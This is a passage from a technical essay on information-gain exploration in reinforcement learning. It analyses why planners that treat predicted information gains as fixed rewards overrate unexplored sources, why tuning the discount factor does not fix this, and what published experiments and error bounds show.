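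A belief-state planner with the same discount factor applies a similar rule with the right value for B. Leaving now is worth 0.599 × 0.98 = 0.586 nats. Waiting one step loses 5% of that, or 0.0293 nats, so another flip of A is worthwhile as long as it yields more. On average, the fifteenth flip yields 0.0293 nats, just above the threshold, and the sixteenth yields 0.0277. The exact stopping point depends on the outcomes. The agent leaves after thirteen flips if all of them match, after fourteen if exactly one differs from the rest, and otherwise after fifteen.

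Suppose the agent has 40 steps in total. The corridor takes 10 of them, leaving 30 flips. The table compares three plans by the total information each is expected to gain in those 40 steps, and by the discounted total that the planner is supposed to maximise.

| Plan | Flips of A and B in 40 steps | Information in 40 steps (nats) | Discounted total, unlimited time (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never leave A | 40 and 0 | 1.46 | 0.98 |
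| Leave after 2 flips | 2 and 28 | 1.63 | 0.85 |
| Leave after 15 flips | 15 and 15 | 2.04 | 1.10 |

Leaving after two flips loses about a fifth of the information available from an even split. It is also worse than never leaving, by the planner's own discounted measure, because the agent leaves a coin that would have given it another 0.73 nats, discounted from that moment, to reach one worth 0.59.

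### Why the fresh coin looks too good

The planner overrates each coin by a factor that depends on how much the agent has already learned. If the factor were the same for both coins, the overrating would do no harm, because the better choice would still look better.

| Flips already made | Value credited to endless flipping (nats) | True discounted value (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.86 | 0.98 | 3.9 |
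| 2 | 2.12 | 0.73 | 2.9 |
| 15 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.097 | 0.083 | 1.2 |

The information gained from flipping a coin falls fastest at the start, by 29% after the first flip. Assuming that the gain will last is therefore a large error for a new coin but a small one for a coin that has been flipped many times. The planner overrates unexplored places most, so an agent will tend to leave a half-explored place for an unexplored one too soon.

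The bias can only go one way here. Sun and colleagues' proof that later samples are never worth more than the first on average means that permanent first-flip gains can't understate what a coin will yield. (The argument is this simple only because the flips don't affect where the agent can go. In a maze, each outcome also moves the agent, and the planner's frozen transition probabilities add an error of their own.)

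The problem gets worse with Little and Sommer's version of predicted information gain, which falls faster. With this reward, the fixed-reward planner values a fresh coin at about 7.5 times its true discounted value and leaves A after one flip, while a planner that accounts for the decline stays for about eight flips.

This bias can be useful when the agent is looking for an external reward. Sorg and colleagues set their bonus high enough that the agent is probably optimistic about the world, so that it won't ignore an opportunity it hasn't yet tried. An agent that overrates an unfamiliar room goes in and corrects its mistake, but it may never enter a room it underrates, and so never learn that it was wrong. When information is the agent's only aim, however, walking ten steps down the corridor means giving up ten flips, which is a bad choice while it can still learn a lot from coin A.

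### What replanning does and does not correct

Replanning keeps the table up to date. After two flips of A, the agent recomputes the gain from its new belief and no longer expects 0.193 nats per flip from A. The new table is correct for the agent's current belief, but the planner again assumes that this belief will never change, so it expects B's gain to last, as it did with A's.

In the one-way corridor, the agent flips B twice, finds that the next flip is worth about 0.106 nats, and replans, but this correction comes too late because the agent can't return to A.

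If the agent could turn back and used the average gains, it would flip A twice, walk to B, flip that six times, walk back, flip A ten more times and set off again. In 40 steps it would make 18 flips and learn 1.59 nats, slightly less than if it could not turn back. With each new table the agent can see its last mistake, but it has to walk another ten steps to correct it.

The agent also doesn't become more cautious with experience. If the corridor continues past B, with a fresh coin every ten steps, the fixed-reward planner flips each coin twice and moves on. It learns 0.027 nats per step, including the steps spent walking, whereas flipping each coin nine times would yield 0.043. The gain has fallen at every coin the agent has visited, but the procedure doesn't use that experience to forecast the fall at the next coin.

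Replanning more often can't fix this, because the agent in the example already replans after every step. Replanning less often adds a second error, because the table then doesn't reflect what the agent has learned since it last replanned. *Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless recommends rerunning value iteration only every few steps to save computation.

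### When the approximation is harmless

The approximation is exact when a plan can't sample the same source twice. For example, if the agent walks past a row of unrelated coins and can flip each only once, the table has the correct gain for every flip. More generally, the error stays small if the agent revisits few sources within the planning horizon, or has already sampled them so often that their gains barely change with another sample.

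The assumption also does no harm when moving is free. If coins A and B lie side by side, the fixed-reward planner flips whichever offers more information at the moment, then replans. Little and Sommer used the same greedy rule for a comparison agent that could jump to any state at every step. The rule is optimal for such an agent as long as each source's gain falls steadily, because choosing one source never puts another out of reach. The corridor matters so much in the example because the agent there has to walk.

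In the third case, the planner can get the values badly wrong and still make the right choices. Suppose that each coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The first flip reveals which, yielding ln 2 = 0.693 nats, and later flips yield nothing. The fixed-reward planner values a fresh coin at 13.9 nats, twenty times the correct value. It still flips A once and then moves to B, which is the best plan. Overvaluing unexplored places does not make the plan worse if there is nothing left to learn from the explored ones.

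This probably explains much of the success Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues had with the approximation. They note that treating the gains as fixed rewards "would be exact if the utility did not change", and they assume the utility changes slowly. In one of their tests, the agent explores a chain of 50 states. Two actions lead to the neighbouring states, but which action leads which way varies randomly along the chain. Each episode lasts only nine steps more than the chain's length, so the agent has to choose correctly almost every time to reach the far end.

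The gains in that test fall quickly. With the researchers' prior and fifty possible destinations, the formula predicts a gain of 3.76 nats from the first try of an action and 0.50 from the second. Their discount factor was 0.9999, so the planner values an endlessly repeatable action at ten thousand times its current gain. The agent still typically tried every transition within 11 episodes, compared with 18 for MAX, an earlier method that plans by tree search. Because the moves were deterministic, one try revealed nearly everything about an action, and the overrated actions were the ones the agent needed to try next. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixed rewards, since MAX also estimates information gain differently, and neither method is a full belief-state planner.

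A short horizon limits the error too, but it can cause a different one. Little and Sommer's planner adds up the gains from only eleven steps (the current action and ten more), so with their discount factor a repeated gain counts at most 8.6 times instead of twenty. In the corridor, such a planner would count only one flip of B, in the last step of its horizon, and would stay at A for about 35 flips, which is far too long. In their mazes, the average distance between two rooms was usually more than ten steps, yet the agents still explored well. Little and Sommer suggest two reasons. Informative states probably lie close together, so heading for a near one also brings the agent closer to the others. Moves are also noisy, so the agent may reach a distant room within ten steps even when the expected journey is much longer, and the planner takes that possibility into account.

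## Can the discount factor correct for diminishing returns?

A smaller discount factor gives later steps less weight, so it reduces the fixed-reward planner's overestimate of a fresh source, but it doesn't guarantee better choices. In the two-coin example, a smaller γ helps only if someone has chosen it to suit the length of the corridor.

### The case for discounting

Little and Sommer argue that predicted gains fall steadily, and only for the sources the agent has sampled. Their evidence for the steady fall was an average over 200 worlds of each type, with up to 19 observations of each source. Repeat visits are also more likely late in a plan than early, so discounting later steps mostly removes value that the planner shouldn't have counted.

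Lowering the discount factor corrects exactly for diminishing returns when an agent samples one source at every step and each gain is smaller than the last by a fixed percentage. Suppose each sample yields 10% less than the one before, and the agent discounts delay at 0.95. Each gain then counts for 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 times the previous one, so the stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.855) = 6.9 times the first gain. A planner that assumes fixed rewards and uses γ = 0.95 would calculate 20 times the first gain, but lowering its γ to 0.855 gives the correct value of 6.9. The correction stays exact after any number of samples because the remaining gains always fall at the same rate. Something similar holds for an agent that tours several such sources in a regular order, since the number of samples then grows in step with time.

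Little and Sommer's experiments don't show how much discounting helped. In 2013, Little and Sommer used a γ of 0.95 and didn't compare it with other values. In the 2011 version, they made the same suggestion about the discount factor, but their planner looked ten steps ahead with γ = 1, which means no discounting. Planning ahead brought the largest improvement in the mazes in both versions, so good exploration there evidently didn't depend on the discount.

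### Walking uses up no information

A discount factor reduces rewards according to how many steps have passed, while the information gained from each new sample declines with the number of samples already taken from that source. *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies rewards with diminishing returns, and in one of its standard constructions, a path's value depends on the set of states it visits, regardless of when it visits them. Similarly, in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), the reward from a foraging patch falls exponentially with the number of steps the agent spends inside it, and steps outside don't count.

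A planner that uses γ to represent the decline therefore also reduces the value of sources the agent hasn't sampled. Suppose a one-way corridor of twenty steps separates two of the sources from the last example, each losing 10% per sample. With delay discounted at 0.95, the far source should keep 36% of its value, but lowering γ to 0.855 leaves it only 4%. As a result, the agent samples the near source 30 times before leaving, when 20 would be best.

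With a corridor of one step, the same planner leaves too early, after 2 samples instead of 11. It now values each source correctly on its own, but it compares only leaving at once with staying forever. It overlooks the option of taking a few more samples and then leaving, because in its model the near source never gets worse. So even when information falls by a constant fraction, the γ that values each source correctly doesn't make the agent leave at the right time.

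### Information doesn't fall by a constant fraction

The uniform coin fits a discount factor less well. Its second flip is worth 71% of the first, its third 78% of the second, its eleventh 92% of the tenth, and its hundred-and-first 99% of the hundredth. This follows from the approximate gain of $1/(2n)$ nats for the $n$th flip, which makes the ratio of one gain to the previous one about

$$\frac{1/(2(n+1))}{1/(2n)} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

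The ratio of successive gains rises towards 1, whereas a discount factor stays the same at every step. A coin whose gain kept falling by 29% per flip would yield only 0.66 nats in total, however many times the agent flipped it. The uniform coin yields that much in its first six flips, and its total keeps growing without limit.

We can also work out which γ would make the fixed-reward planner value a coin correctly when the agent's true discount for delay is 0.95. The answer changes as the agent learns:

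| Flips already made | γ that gives the coin its correct value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 15 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.94 |

A planner comparing a fresh coin with a familiar one would need two different factors in the same calculation.

Sources also differ in how quickly an agent can learn about them. In Little and Sommer's 1-2-3 Worlds, a type of environment, every state has three actions. Action 1 always leads to the same target state, action 2 leads to one of two targets with equal probability, and action 3 to one of three. The agent knows this rule but not which states are the targets. One try reveals everything about action 1. It takes three tries on average to see both targets of action 2, and five and a half to see all three targets of action 3. For action 1, the γ that corrects the planner's estimate is zero, because a second try teaches the agent nothing. But with γ at zero,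 the planner would count only the gain from the current step, so it couldn't plan a route to any other source of information.

The gain from action 2 is even less like a discounted reward. Once the agent has seen one target, each further try has an even chance of revealing the other. The expected gain stays the same while the first target keeps appearing, then drops to zero when the second appears. The average gain over many runs falls smoothly, but the agent has only one run.

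### One discount factor, three corridors

The example with two uniform coins shows what these problems cost. With a corridor of $L$ steps, the fixed-reward planner compares $g_A/(1-\gamma)$ for coin A, where $g_A$ is A's current gain, with $\gamma^L \times 0.193/(1-\gamma)$ for coin B. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ cancels, so the agent leaves A as soon as

$$g_A < \gamma^L \times 0.193$$

The overestimate that discounting was supposed to correct no longer affects the comparison. Changing γ affects only how much the planner discounts B for the walk.

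The table shows how many times the agent flips A before leaving and how much information, in nats, it can expect to gain in 40 steps. Where the number of flips depends on how the coin lands, the table gives the range. The figures are calculations for this example, not experimental results.

| γ | Corridor of 5 steps | Corridor of 10 steps | Corridor of 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | never leaves: 1.46 | never leaves: 1.46 | never leaves: 1.46 |
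| 0.66 | 16–19 flips: 2.18 | never leaves: 1.46 | never leaves: 1.46 |
| 0.83 | 4–5 flips: 1.88 | 13–15 flips: 2.04 | never leaves: 1.46 |
| 0.92 | 2 flips: 1.70 | 3–4 flips: 1.75 | 10–12 flips: 1.70 |
| 0.95 | 1 flip: 1.58 | 2 flips: 1.63 | 5 flips: 1.62 |
| 0.99 | 1 flip: 1.58 | 1 flip: 1.51 | 1 flip: 1.32 |
| Even split of the flips | 2.18 | 2.04 | 1.71 |

With γ = 0.5 and a corridor of ten steps, the planner divides B's value by 1,024, so the agent spends all 40 steps on A. With γ = 0.99, the planner barely reduces B's value to account for the walk, and the agent leaves after one flip. If the corridor has twenty steps, leaving this early is worse than never leaving.

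For each corridor, some γ does about as well as an even split. This γ is about 0.66 for five steps, 0.83 for ten and 0.92 for twenty. The values differ because the agent should leave when A's gain has dropped to a particular fraction of a fresh coin's, and γ raised to the number of steps must equal that fraction. For ten steps the fraction is about 0.15, and the tenth root of 0.15 is about 0.83.

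Tuning γ still helps. A γ of 0.83 loses about 14% of the available information in the corridors of five and twenty steps, while 0.95 loses 27% in the shortest corridor and 20% in the middle one. Someone who knew roughly how far apart the sources were could choose a reasonable compromise. But an agent exploring an unknown maze doesn't know the distances in advance, and they vary within a single maze.

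The best γ also depends on how long the agent has. With the ten-step corridor, it is about 0.90 when the agent has 20 steps in total and about 0.77 when it has 80, although a longer future normally calls for a γ closer to 1. The agent with more time should flip A more often before leaving, and a smaller γ is the only way to keep it there.

A γ of 0.83 works for the ten-step corridor because two errors happen to cancel. A belief-state planner with the same γ would flip A about 31 times before leaving, because such heavy discounting greatly reduces the value of rewards ten steps away. The fixed-reward planner discounts those rewards just as heavily, but it also overrates the fresh coin at the end of the corridor, so it leaves sooner, after about 14 flips, which is close to the best plan for 40 steps.

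The tendency to stay also appears in trained agents that can see a reward running out. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained twelve simulated foragers, three at each of four discount factors, in a flat world with two patches. The reward falls by about 1% with each step inside a patch, and entering one patch refills the other. The colour of a patch shows how much reward is left, so the agents don't have to assume that it will last.

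The foragers left a patch after 122 steps on average and then travelled for 58. Wispinski and colleagues compared them with the marginal value theorem, Charnov's rule for when to leave a patch. By that standard, the agents stayed about 16 steps too long, and those with a γ closer to 1 overstayed less. Discounting explains why they left too late rather than too early, since the reward in the next patch comes only after a walk. The study had only twelve agents, and their reward was not information, but the result supports the two-coin calculation, in which extra discounting keeps an agent too long at a source it already knows is running out.

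### What discounting does achieve

An agent with no time limit needs a way to keep its totals finite. Sun and colleagues point out that the expected information from $T$ flips of a uniform coin grows like the logarithm of $T$. A thousand flips yield about 3.0 nats and a million yield about 6.5. This growth is slow but has no upper limit, so flipping forever has infinite value. Flipping only at every second step and doing nothing in between is plainly a worse plan, but its value is also infinite, so a planner that compares only the totals can't rank one above the other.

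With any γ below 1, the coin's total becomes finite. For worlds with finitely many states and actions, Sun and colleagues prove this using the result that later samples are never worth more than the first on average. If $g$ is the largest predicted gain available now, cutting the plan off after $\tau$ steps omits at most

$$\frac{g\,\gamma^\tau}{1-\gamma}$$

For a fresh coin and a γ of 0.95, a plan that covers the first hundred steps misses at most 0.023 nats.

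Sun and colleagues also give γ a concrete meaning. Suppose that after each action the agent has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of having to leave the environment. It gets the information from the current action either way, and it gets the later information only if it can continue. If $\bar g$ is the predicted gain from the current action and $V'$ is the expected value of continuing, the total is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\bar g + \gamma\,(\bar g + V') = \bar g + \gamma V'$$

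This is the ordinary discounted sum, with $\gamma^k$ as the probability that the agent survives the next $k$ steps. For a fixed policy, the discounted value is therefore the average of the undiscounted values over the agent's possible lifespans. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the agent can expect to take 20 actions and has a 60% chance of surviving a ten-step walk.

This interpretation is common in reinforcement learning. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it with two other uses of γ: keeping an infinite sum bounded and weighing immediate rewards against later ones. *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling* (2020) adds that discounted values are correct only if the discount is part of the original problem, as a real probability of entering a state with no further reward.

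A γ chosen to imitate diminishing returns fails that condition. A γ of 0.83 would mean that the agent expects about six actions and has a 16% chance of reaching coin B alive, but the agent in the example is certain to have 40 steps. If it did face a real risk of interruption, γ would already have to represent that risk and couldn't also represent diminishing returns. Moskovitz, Hromadka and colleagues (2023), in *A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards*, avoid this conflict by keeping γ for delay and adding a second factor that depends on the number of visits.

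### When discounted information is still infinite

Discounting can fail even to keep the total finite. Sun and colleagues construct a case with an infinite row of slot machines, where machine $n$ has $n$ possible outcomes with unknown probabilities. Under their prior, the expected information gain from the first pull of machine $n$ grows like $\ln n$.

At step $t$, the agent can use only the first $e^{e^{t^2}}$ machines. That number is finite at every step, but it grows so fast that the best first pull available is worth roughly $e^{t^2}$ nats. After discounting, the gain at step $t$ is about

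$$\gamma^t e^{t^2}$$

With γ = 0.95, this is 2.6 nats at step 1, 49 at step 2 and 6,900 at step 3. With γ = 0.5, it is 1.4, 14 and 1,000. A smaller γ delays the growth but can't stop it, because $t^2$ eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of $t$. If the best gain only doubled at each step, any γ below 0.5 would stop the growth.

Sun and colleagues conclude that an infinite horizon makes sense only if the total information in an environment, or its growth rate, has a limit. Little and Sommer's maze meets this requirement because the agent has at most 144 transition distributions to learn about.

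## How large is the error in theory and in experiments?

Sun and colleagues prove that the relative error of the fixed-reward approximation eventually disappears as the agent learns, but only after so many observations that little is left to learn. In experiments, agents that plan with the approximation usually explore better than agents that don't plan, but that comparison doesn't measure how much they lose by treating the reward as fixed.

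### The error shrinks with the square of experience

Sun and colleagues study worlds with finitely many states and actions in which the agent starts with a Dirichlet prior for each action's outcomes. A Dirichlet prior works like a set of imagined earlier observations. The uniform coin's prior, for example, amounts to one head and one tail. Let $c$ be the number of observations, real and imagined, of the state-action pair that the agent has tried least. If $q$ is the exact value of an action under belief-state planning and $\tilde q$ is its fixed-reward value, then

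$$|q - \tilde q| \le \frac{K}{c^2}$$

where $K$ depends only on the discount factor and the number of states, $S$. The proof has five steps:

1. The exact and fixed-reward equations differ only in the belief they use after the next observation. The error at one step is therefore the amount by which a single observation can change the value of the future.
2. An observation changes the gain from its own source. After $n$ observations that gain is below $(S-1)/(2n)$, and one more usually changes it by something like $1/n^2$. A rare outcome can change it more, as the first tail after a hundred heads does. The proof therefore weights each change by the probability of the outcome, and the weighted change never exceeds $S/(2n^2)$.
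3. The observation also shifts the estimated transition probabilities, by a fraction of about $1/n$. These probabilities multiply future values, which are themselves at most $(S-1)/(2(1-\gamma)c)$, so this effect is of order $1/c^2$ too.
4. The agent may return to the same source many times, and the change matters at every return. Adding up the discounted effects multiplies the total by at most $S/(1-\gamma)$.
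5. The planner ignores every later observation as well as the next one. If $\delta$ is the error from ignoring one observation and $E$ is the largest error anywhere, then $E \le \gamma\delta + \gamma E$, which gives $E \le \gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

The third, fourth and fifth steps each contribute a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $K$ grows roughly as $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ when γ approaches 1. Sun and colleagues don't write $K$ out, but we can follow the constants through their proof and get

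$$K = \frac{\gamma S}{2(1-\gamma)^2}\left[S + \frac{\gamma(S-1)}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

For a source with two outcomes, $K$ is 6 at γ = 0.5, about 8,000 at γ = 0.95, and about a million at γ = 0.99.

### Why the bound is uninformative early on

The next table compares the bound with the actual error for endless flipping of the uniform coin at γ = 0.95. The last column gives a simpler limit on the error. Every gain is below $(S-1)/(2c)$, so the exact value and the fixed-reward value are each at most $10/c$ nats, and so is the difference between them.

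| Flips already made | Actual error (nats) | Bound $K/c^2$ (nats) | Simple limit $10/c$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.88 | 1,995 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 499 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 0.22 | 28 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.77 | 0.098 |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

The bound drops below the simple limit only after about 800 flips, so before that it adds nothing to the fact that later gains are small.

The agent needs many more observations in a larger world. With Dirichlet priors and as many states and actions as the six-by-six maze, the bound is tighter than the corresponding simple limit only once the agent has observed every room-action pair about 13,700 times, or about two million steps in all. Because $c$ is the count for the least-tried pair, the bound stays loose if even one pair has rarely been tried.

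The bound does get the rate right. After $n$ flips of the coin, with $n$ large, the next gain is about $1/(2n)$ and each further flip lowers it by about $1/(2n^2)$. The fixed-reward planner therefore overstates the gain from the flip $k$ steps ahead by about $k/(2n^2)$. Adding up these errors with discounting gives

$$\frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{k} k\,\gamma^k = \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^2 n^2}$$

or $190/n^2$ at γ = 0.95. This falls with the square of $n$, as the bound does, but the constant is about forty times smaller than $K$. It also grows more slowly as γ approaches 1, as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ instead of $1/(1-\gamma)^3$.

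### The ratio of the two values

Because the exact value is also shrinking, the gap could shrink and still be large relative to it. Sun and colleagues therefore also prove that the ratio $q/\tilde q$ tends to 1 with probability one. The proof assumes that an agent picking actions at random could get from any state to any other, and that the agent always takes the action with the highest fixed-reward value.

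Under those conditions the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. If it stopped trying some of them, their predicted gains would stay fixed while the gains from the actions it still tried fell towards zero. Eventually one of the abandoned actions would have the highest value in a state the agent keeps visiting, and the agent would take it. So $c$ grows without limit.

The rest of the proof uses a lower bound on the gains. Whatever the outcomes, the gain from a source is at least some constant divided by the number of observations, so $\tilde q$ is at least $u/c$ for some constant $u > 0$. The gap is at most $K/c^2$, so the relative error is at most $K/(uc)$, which goes to zero as $c$ grows.

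For the coin at γ = 0.95, the fixed-reward value exceeds the exact value by a fraction of roughly $19/n$ when $n$ is large. The excess is still about 2% after a thousand flips. By then the agent has gained about 3.0 nats, and the next thousand flips will add only 0.35. The approximation is optimal only in the long run, although Sun and colleagues conclude that they have established its "optimality".

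The two-coin world with its one-way corridor doesn't meet the first condition, so the count for coin A stops growing once the agent leaves.

### Two clusters and a long corridor

Sun and colleagues tested the approximation in a world with 60 states. Two clusters of five states lie at opposite ends of a corridor of 50. The agent has two actions, which move it reliably along the corridor but have randomly generated transition probabilities inside the clusters. Its prior for each action spreads the weight of one imagined observation evenly over all 60 possible destinations. They compared four methods:

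- random choice between the two actions
- Q-learning, with the information gained from each step as the reward
- a greedy rule that takes the action with the largest predicted gain now
- fixed-reward planning, repeated after every step

In a typical run of 4,000 steps, the random agent had difficulty getting through the corridor, and the Q-learning agent stayed in the cluster where it started. The greedy and planning agents went back and forth between the clusters. The planning agent learned fastest, most clearly early in the run.

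The greedy agent's success shows that crossing this corridor doesn't require planning. Each move there always has the same result, so its predicted gain depends only on how often the agent has made it. The greedy agent takes the direction it has tried less often from its current state, so it eventually gets across. Planning made exploration faster, but a single run can't show how much the advantage varies.

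The theory from the same paper can't explain the result. With 4,000 steps spread across 120 state-action pairs, the least-tried pair has at most 33 real observations. At γ = 0.95, the bound at the end of the run would be over 11,000 nats, although neither value could exceed about 17.

### Q-learning on old gains

Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action from experience, without building a model of the world. After moving from $s$ to $s'$ and receiving reward $r$, the agent updates its estimate for the action it took:

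$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far each new experience moves the estimate.

The step from the cluster into the corridor always has the same result, so its reward drops sharply after the first time. With the prior in the experiment, the first such step yields 3.12 nats, the second 0.19, the third 0.07 and the tenth 0.005. Steps inside the cluster have uncertain outcomes and keep yielding information for longer. According to Sun and colleagues, this is why the value of entering the corridor fell far below the value of staying in the cluster.

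The two methods that use predicted gains avoid the same collapse. After one step into the corridor, the agent still assigns a probability of about 49% to ending up somewhere else next time, so the predicted gain from a second try is 1.72 nats. The agent is right to allow for this, because it doesn't know that the move is reliable. The planning agent can also predict gains in states it has never visited, which a Q-learner can't do because it has no model.

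*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* observes that the bonus for reaching a new area persists in the learned values after the area has stopped being new. As a result, agents tend to explore too much and can get stuck moving between neighbouring states. Suppose past bonuses have raised an action's estimated value to 10, but the action now earns no bonus and leads to nothing of value. With a learning rate of 0.1, each further try removes a tenth of the estimate, so the agent must repeat the action 22 times before the estimate falls below 1. A fixed-reward planner would correct the estimate as soon as it replanned.

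The same work tested what happens when old bonuses mix with an external reward. The bonus depended on visit counts, not information gain. It was zero the first time the agent tried an action in a state and −1 for every repeat. One Q-learner added the bonuses to the external reward and learned a single table of values, while another kept a separate table for exploration. In a simulated taxi task, exploration stopped once the agent had reached a target score in five consecutive tests.

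| | Single table | Separate tables |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Episodes needed | 242 | 111 |
| Average return after exploration stopped | −33.26 | 0.08 |

The agent with a single table couldn't cleanly stop exploring, because the old bonuses remained in the values it used to choose actions. Separate tables keep those bonuses out of the external values, but the exploration table still learns from a changing reward. The full algorithm in the same work therefore recomputes its bonuses after each episode, using the agent's current uncertainty.

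Little and Sommer also tried Q-learning on past information gains and found that it generally did worse than choosing actions at random. It learned slowly at first and caught up later. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had seen the same pattern when they introduced the method in 1995.

### Three kinds of world

Little and Sommer ran the largest of these tests, with 200 worlds of each of three kinds. Dense Worlds have transition probabilities drawn at random, so almost any action can lead anywhere. The mazes have 30 transporters among their walls, all leading to one randomly chosen room. In 1-2-3 Worlds, each action has one, two or three equally likely targets. The agents' priors matched how the researchers generated the worlds. The researchers scored each agent by its missing information, the error remaining in its estimates, which a good explorer reduces quickly.

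The embodiment index measures how much an agent loses because it has to travel. It compares two greedy agents, one that can choose only among the actions in its current state and one that can jump to any state at every step. The index is the relative difference between the areas under their curves of missing information.

| World | States | Actions | Embodiment index | Greedy compared with random action | Added benefit of planning |
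|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense Worlds | 10 | 4 | 0.02 | No improvement | Almost no room for any |
| Mazes | 36 | 4 | 2.59 | No improvement | Largest |
| 1-2-3 Worlds | 10 | 3 | 1.27 | Better | Moderate |

In the mazes, an index of 2.59 means that the walking agent's area was 3.59 times the jumping agent's. In Dense Worlds even random action performed nearly as well as the jumping agent, because the world moves the agent around. An agent can plan a route only where its actions have lasting effects. Little and Sommer measured how much information a random action gives about the agent's position several steps later. In mazes it gives some information about positions far into the future, in 1-2-3 Worlds only about the next few steps, and in Dense Worlds much less.

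The planning agent, with a γ of 0.95 and a ten-step horizon, also beat earlier strategies in the mazes and 1-2-3 Worlds. Always choosing the least-tried action in the current state did not significantly improve on random action in any world. Heading for the least-visited states did worse than random action in Dense Worlds and 1-2-3 Worlds. In mazes it did better than random action but much worse than the planner.

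Changing the reward made less difference in the mazes than planning did. Little and Sommer gave the same planner two other measures of learning: the predicted change in the probability of the most likely outcome, and the predicted total change in all the probabilities. With either measure, the planner still clearly beat random action in the mazes and 1-2-3 Worlds. Information gain did better than the first measure in all three kinds of world, but better than the second only in 1-2-3 Worlds.

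Planning with some measures of belief change can lead an agent to choose less information. Viteri and colleagues give an example in which an agent can get complete information at once or less information in stages. Rewarding the agent for how far its beliefs move can favour the stages, because several small movements add up to more than one large one. Expected information gain favours complete information, because its expected total doesn't depend on how the evidence is divided.

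Little and Sommer also interrupted their agents during exploration and tested how well they would solve tasks they hadn't trained for. In one, the agent had to find the fastest way to a given state. In the other, it was given randomly assigned rewards and had to collect as much reward as possible in 100 steps. Planning on predicted information gain was the only exploration strategy in the top group for both tasks in all three kinds of world. It beat BOSS, an established reinforcement learning algorithm that explored by repeatedly choosing a target state and travelling to it.

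The variety of tasks probably matters for that result. According to *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026), seeking information reduces an agent's reward when its goal stays fixed, but gives it an advantage when an adversary chooses goals after seeing its data. The information gain from an action falls as $1/N$ with the number of visits, while the possible loss of reward from not knowing enough falls only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. After a hundred visits, the information gain has dropped to a hundredth of its starting level and the possible loss to a tenth.

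### What the control with true dynamics isolates

Little and Sommer's planner assumes fixed gains and also relies on estimated transition probabilities, which are a second source of error. Little and Sommer measured the effect of the estimates with a control agent that planned with the true probabilities. The control did better only in the mazes, where the difference was small compared with planning's advantage over greedy or random action. The difference was larger in worlds with longer average paths between states, where an agent has to predict its route further ahead.

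The control was given information about where each action was likely to lead, but it still had to learn from its own observations to predict its gains. Like the ordinary planner, it treated its current gains as permanent, so comparing the two can't show how much that assumption hurts performance.

Comparing the planner with the agent that could jump doesn't isolate this error either. In the mazes, the gap between them combines at least four things: the unavoidable disadvantage of having to walk, the errors in the estimated probabilities, the ten-step horizon and the assumption of fixed gains. The control measures only the errors in the probabilities. In Dense Worlds the combined gap is so small that the assumption can hardly matter, but planning is also least useful there.

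### Success with almost no discounting

Besides the chain of 50 states, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested their fixed-reward planner in worlds where many locations look the same, so the agent has to work out where it is while it builds its map. The algorithm in their paper replans after every step, although they recommend replanning less often.

The test worlds included grids, mazes and four 10 × 10 grids joined by short corridors. On average, ten locations shared each appearance. Every episode lasted 100 steps and began in the same corner. Across 40 runs in each world, the planning agent's maps became almost perfect, while random exploration was much slower and nearly stopped making progress in the more complicated layouts. In another set of mazes, where trying to leave could send the agent back to the start, the time needed grew exponentially with maze size for random exploration and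 closer to linearly for the planning agent.

These results are also evidence about whether discounting corrects the error from fixed gains. The discount factor was 0.9999, so a reward 100 steps away kept 99% of its value. If discounting were the main protection against the error, this agent should have explored badly, but it did well. That may be because its worlds could be learned quickly, or because its advantage over random exploration was large enough to hide a moderate planning error. In the worlds with repeated appearances, the agent was compared only with random exploration.

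### The comparison that would measure the cost

A direct test needs two planners with the same transition probabilities, horizon and discount factor. One would keep the current gains fixed, and the other would lower them after each imagined observation. Any difference in what they learned would then come from the assumption of fixed utility. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) has names for the two sides. A "naive" agent considers only what its actions will do, while a "sophisticated" one also considers how they will change its beliefs. The work describes most demonstrations of active inference up to that time as naive. (Active inference is a theory that derives both perception and action from a single objective.)

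One obstacle is that the number of sequences an exact planner must evaluate grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. In a Dense World, looking three steps ahead means evaluating 64,000 sequences for each decision, which is easy, but looking eleven steps ahead means evaluating about 4 × 10¹⁷. Three steps aren't enough to cross a maze, so an exact test would have to use very small worlds, and a test in larger ones would have to approximate the sophisticated planner as well.

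Recent algorithms don't always use the sophisticated version, even when their theory describes it. Caron and colleagues treat the agent's belief as part of the state in their theory. In their practical algorithm, the agent imagines several possible futures and scores each step by its expected information gain under the current model. It updates that model with real observations but not with imagined ones, so a second imagined visit to the same place gets the same bonus as the first. They report that the method substantially outperforms baselines in tasks with sparse rewards and in pure exploration. This is further evidence that holding the gains fixed within each imagined future is a useful approximation, but it can't show how much better an agent would do without that approximation.

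## Can future information gains be estimated directly?

An agent can forecast how its information gains will fall, because its current beliefs determine what it would believe after any observation it can imagine. A planner that uses these forecasts doesn't need a discount factor to correct for diminishing returns. The obstacle is the number of possible futures, and practical methods differ mainly in how they avoid evaluating all of them.

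### A reward that depends on beliefs

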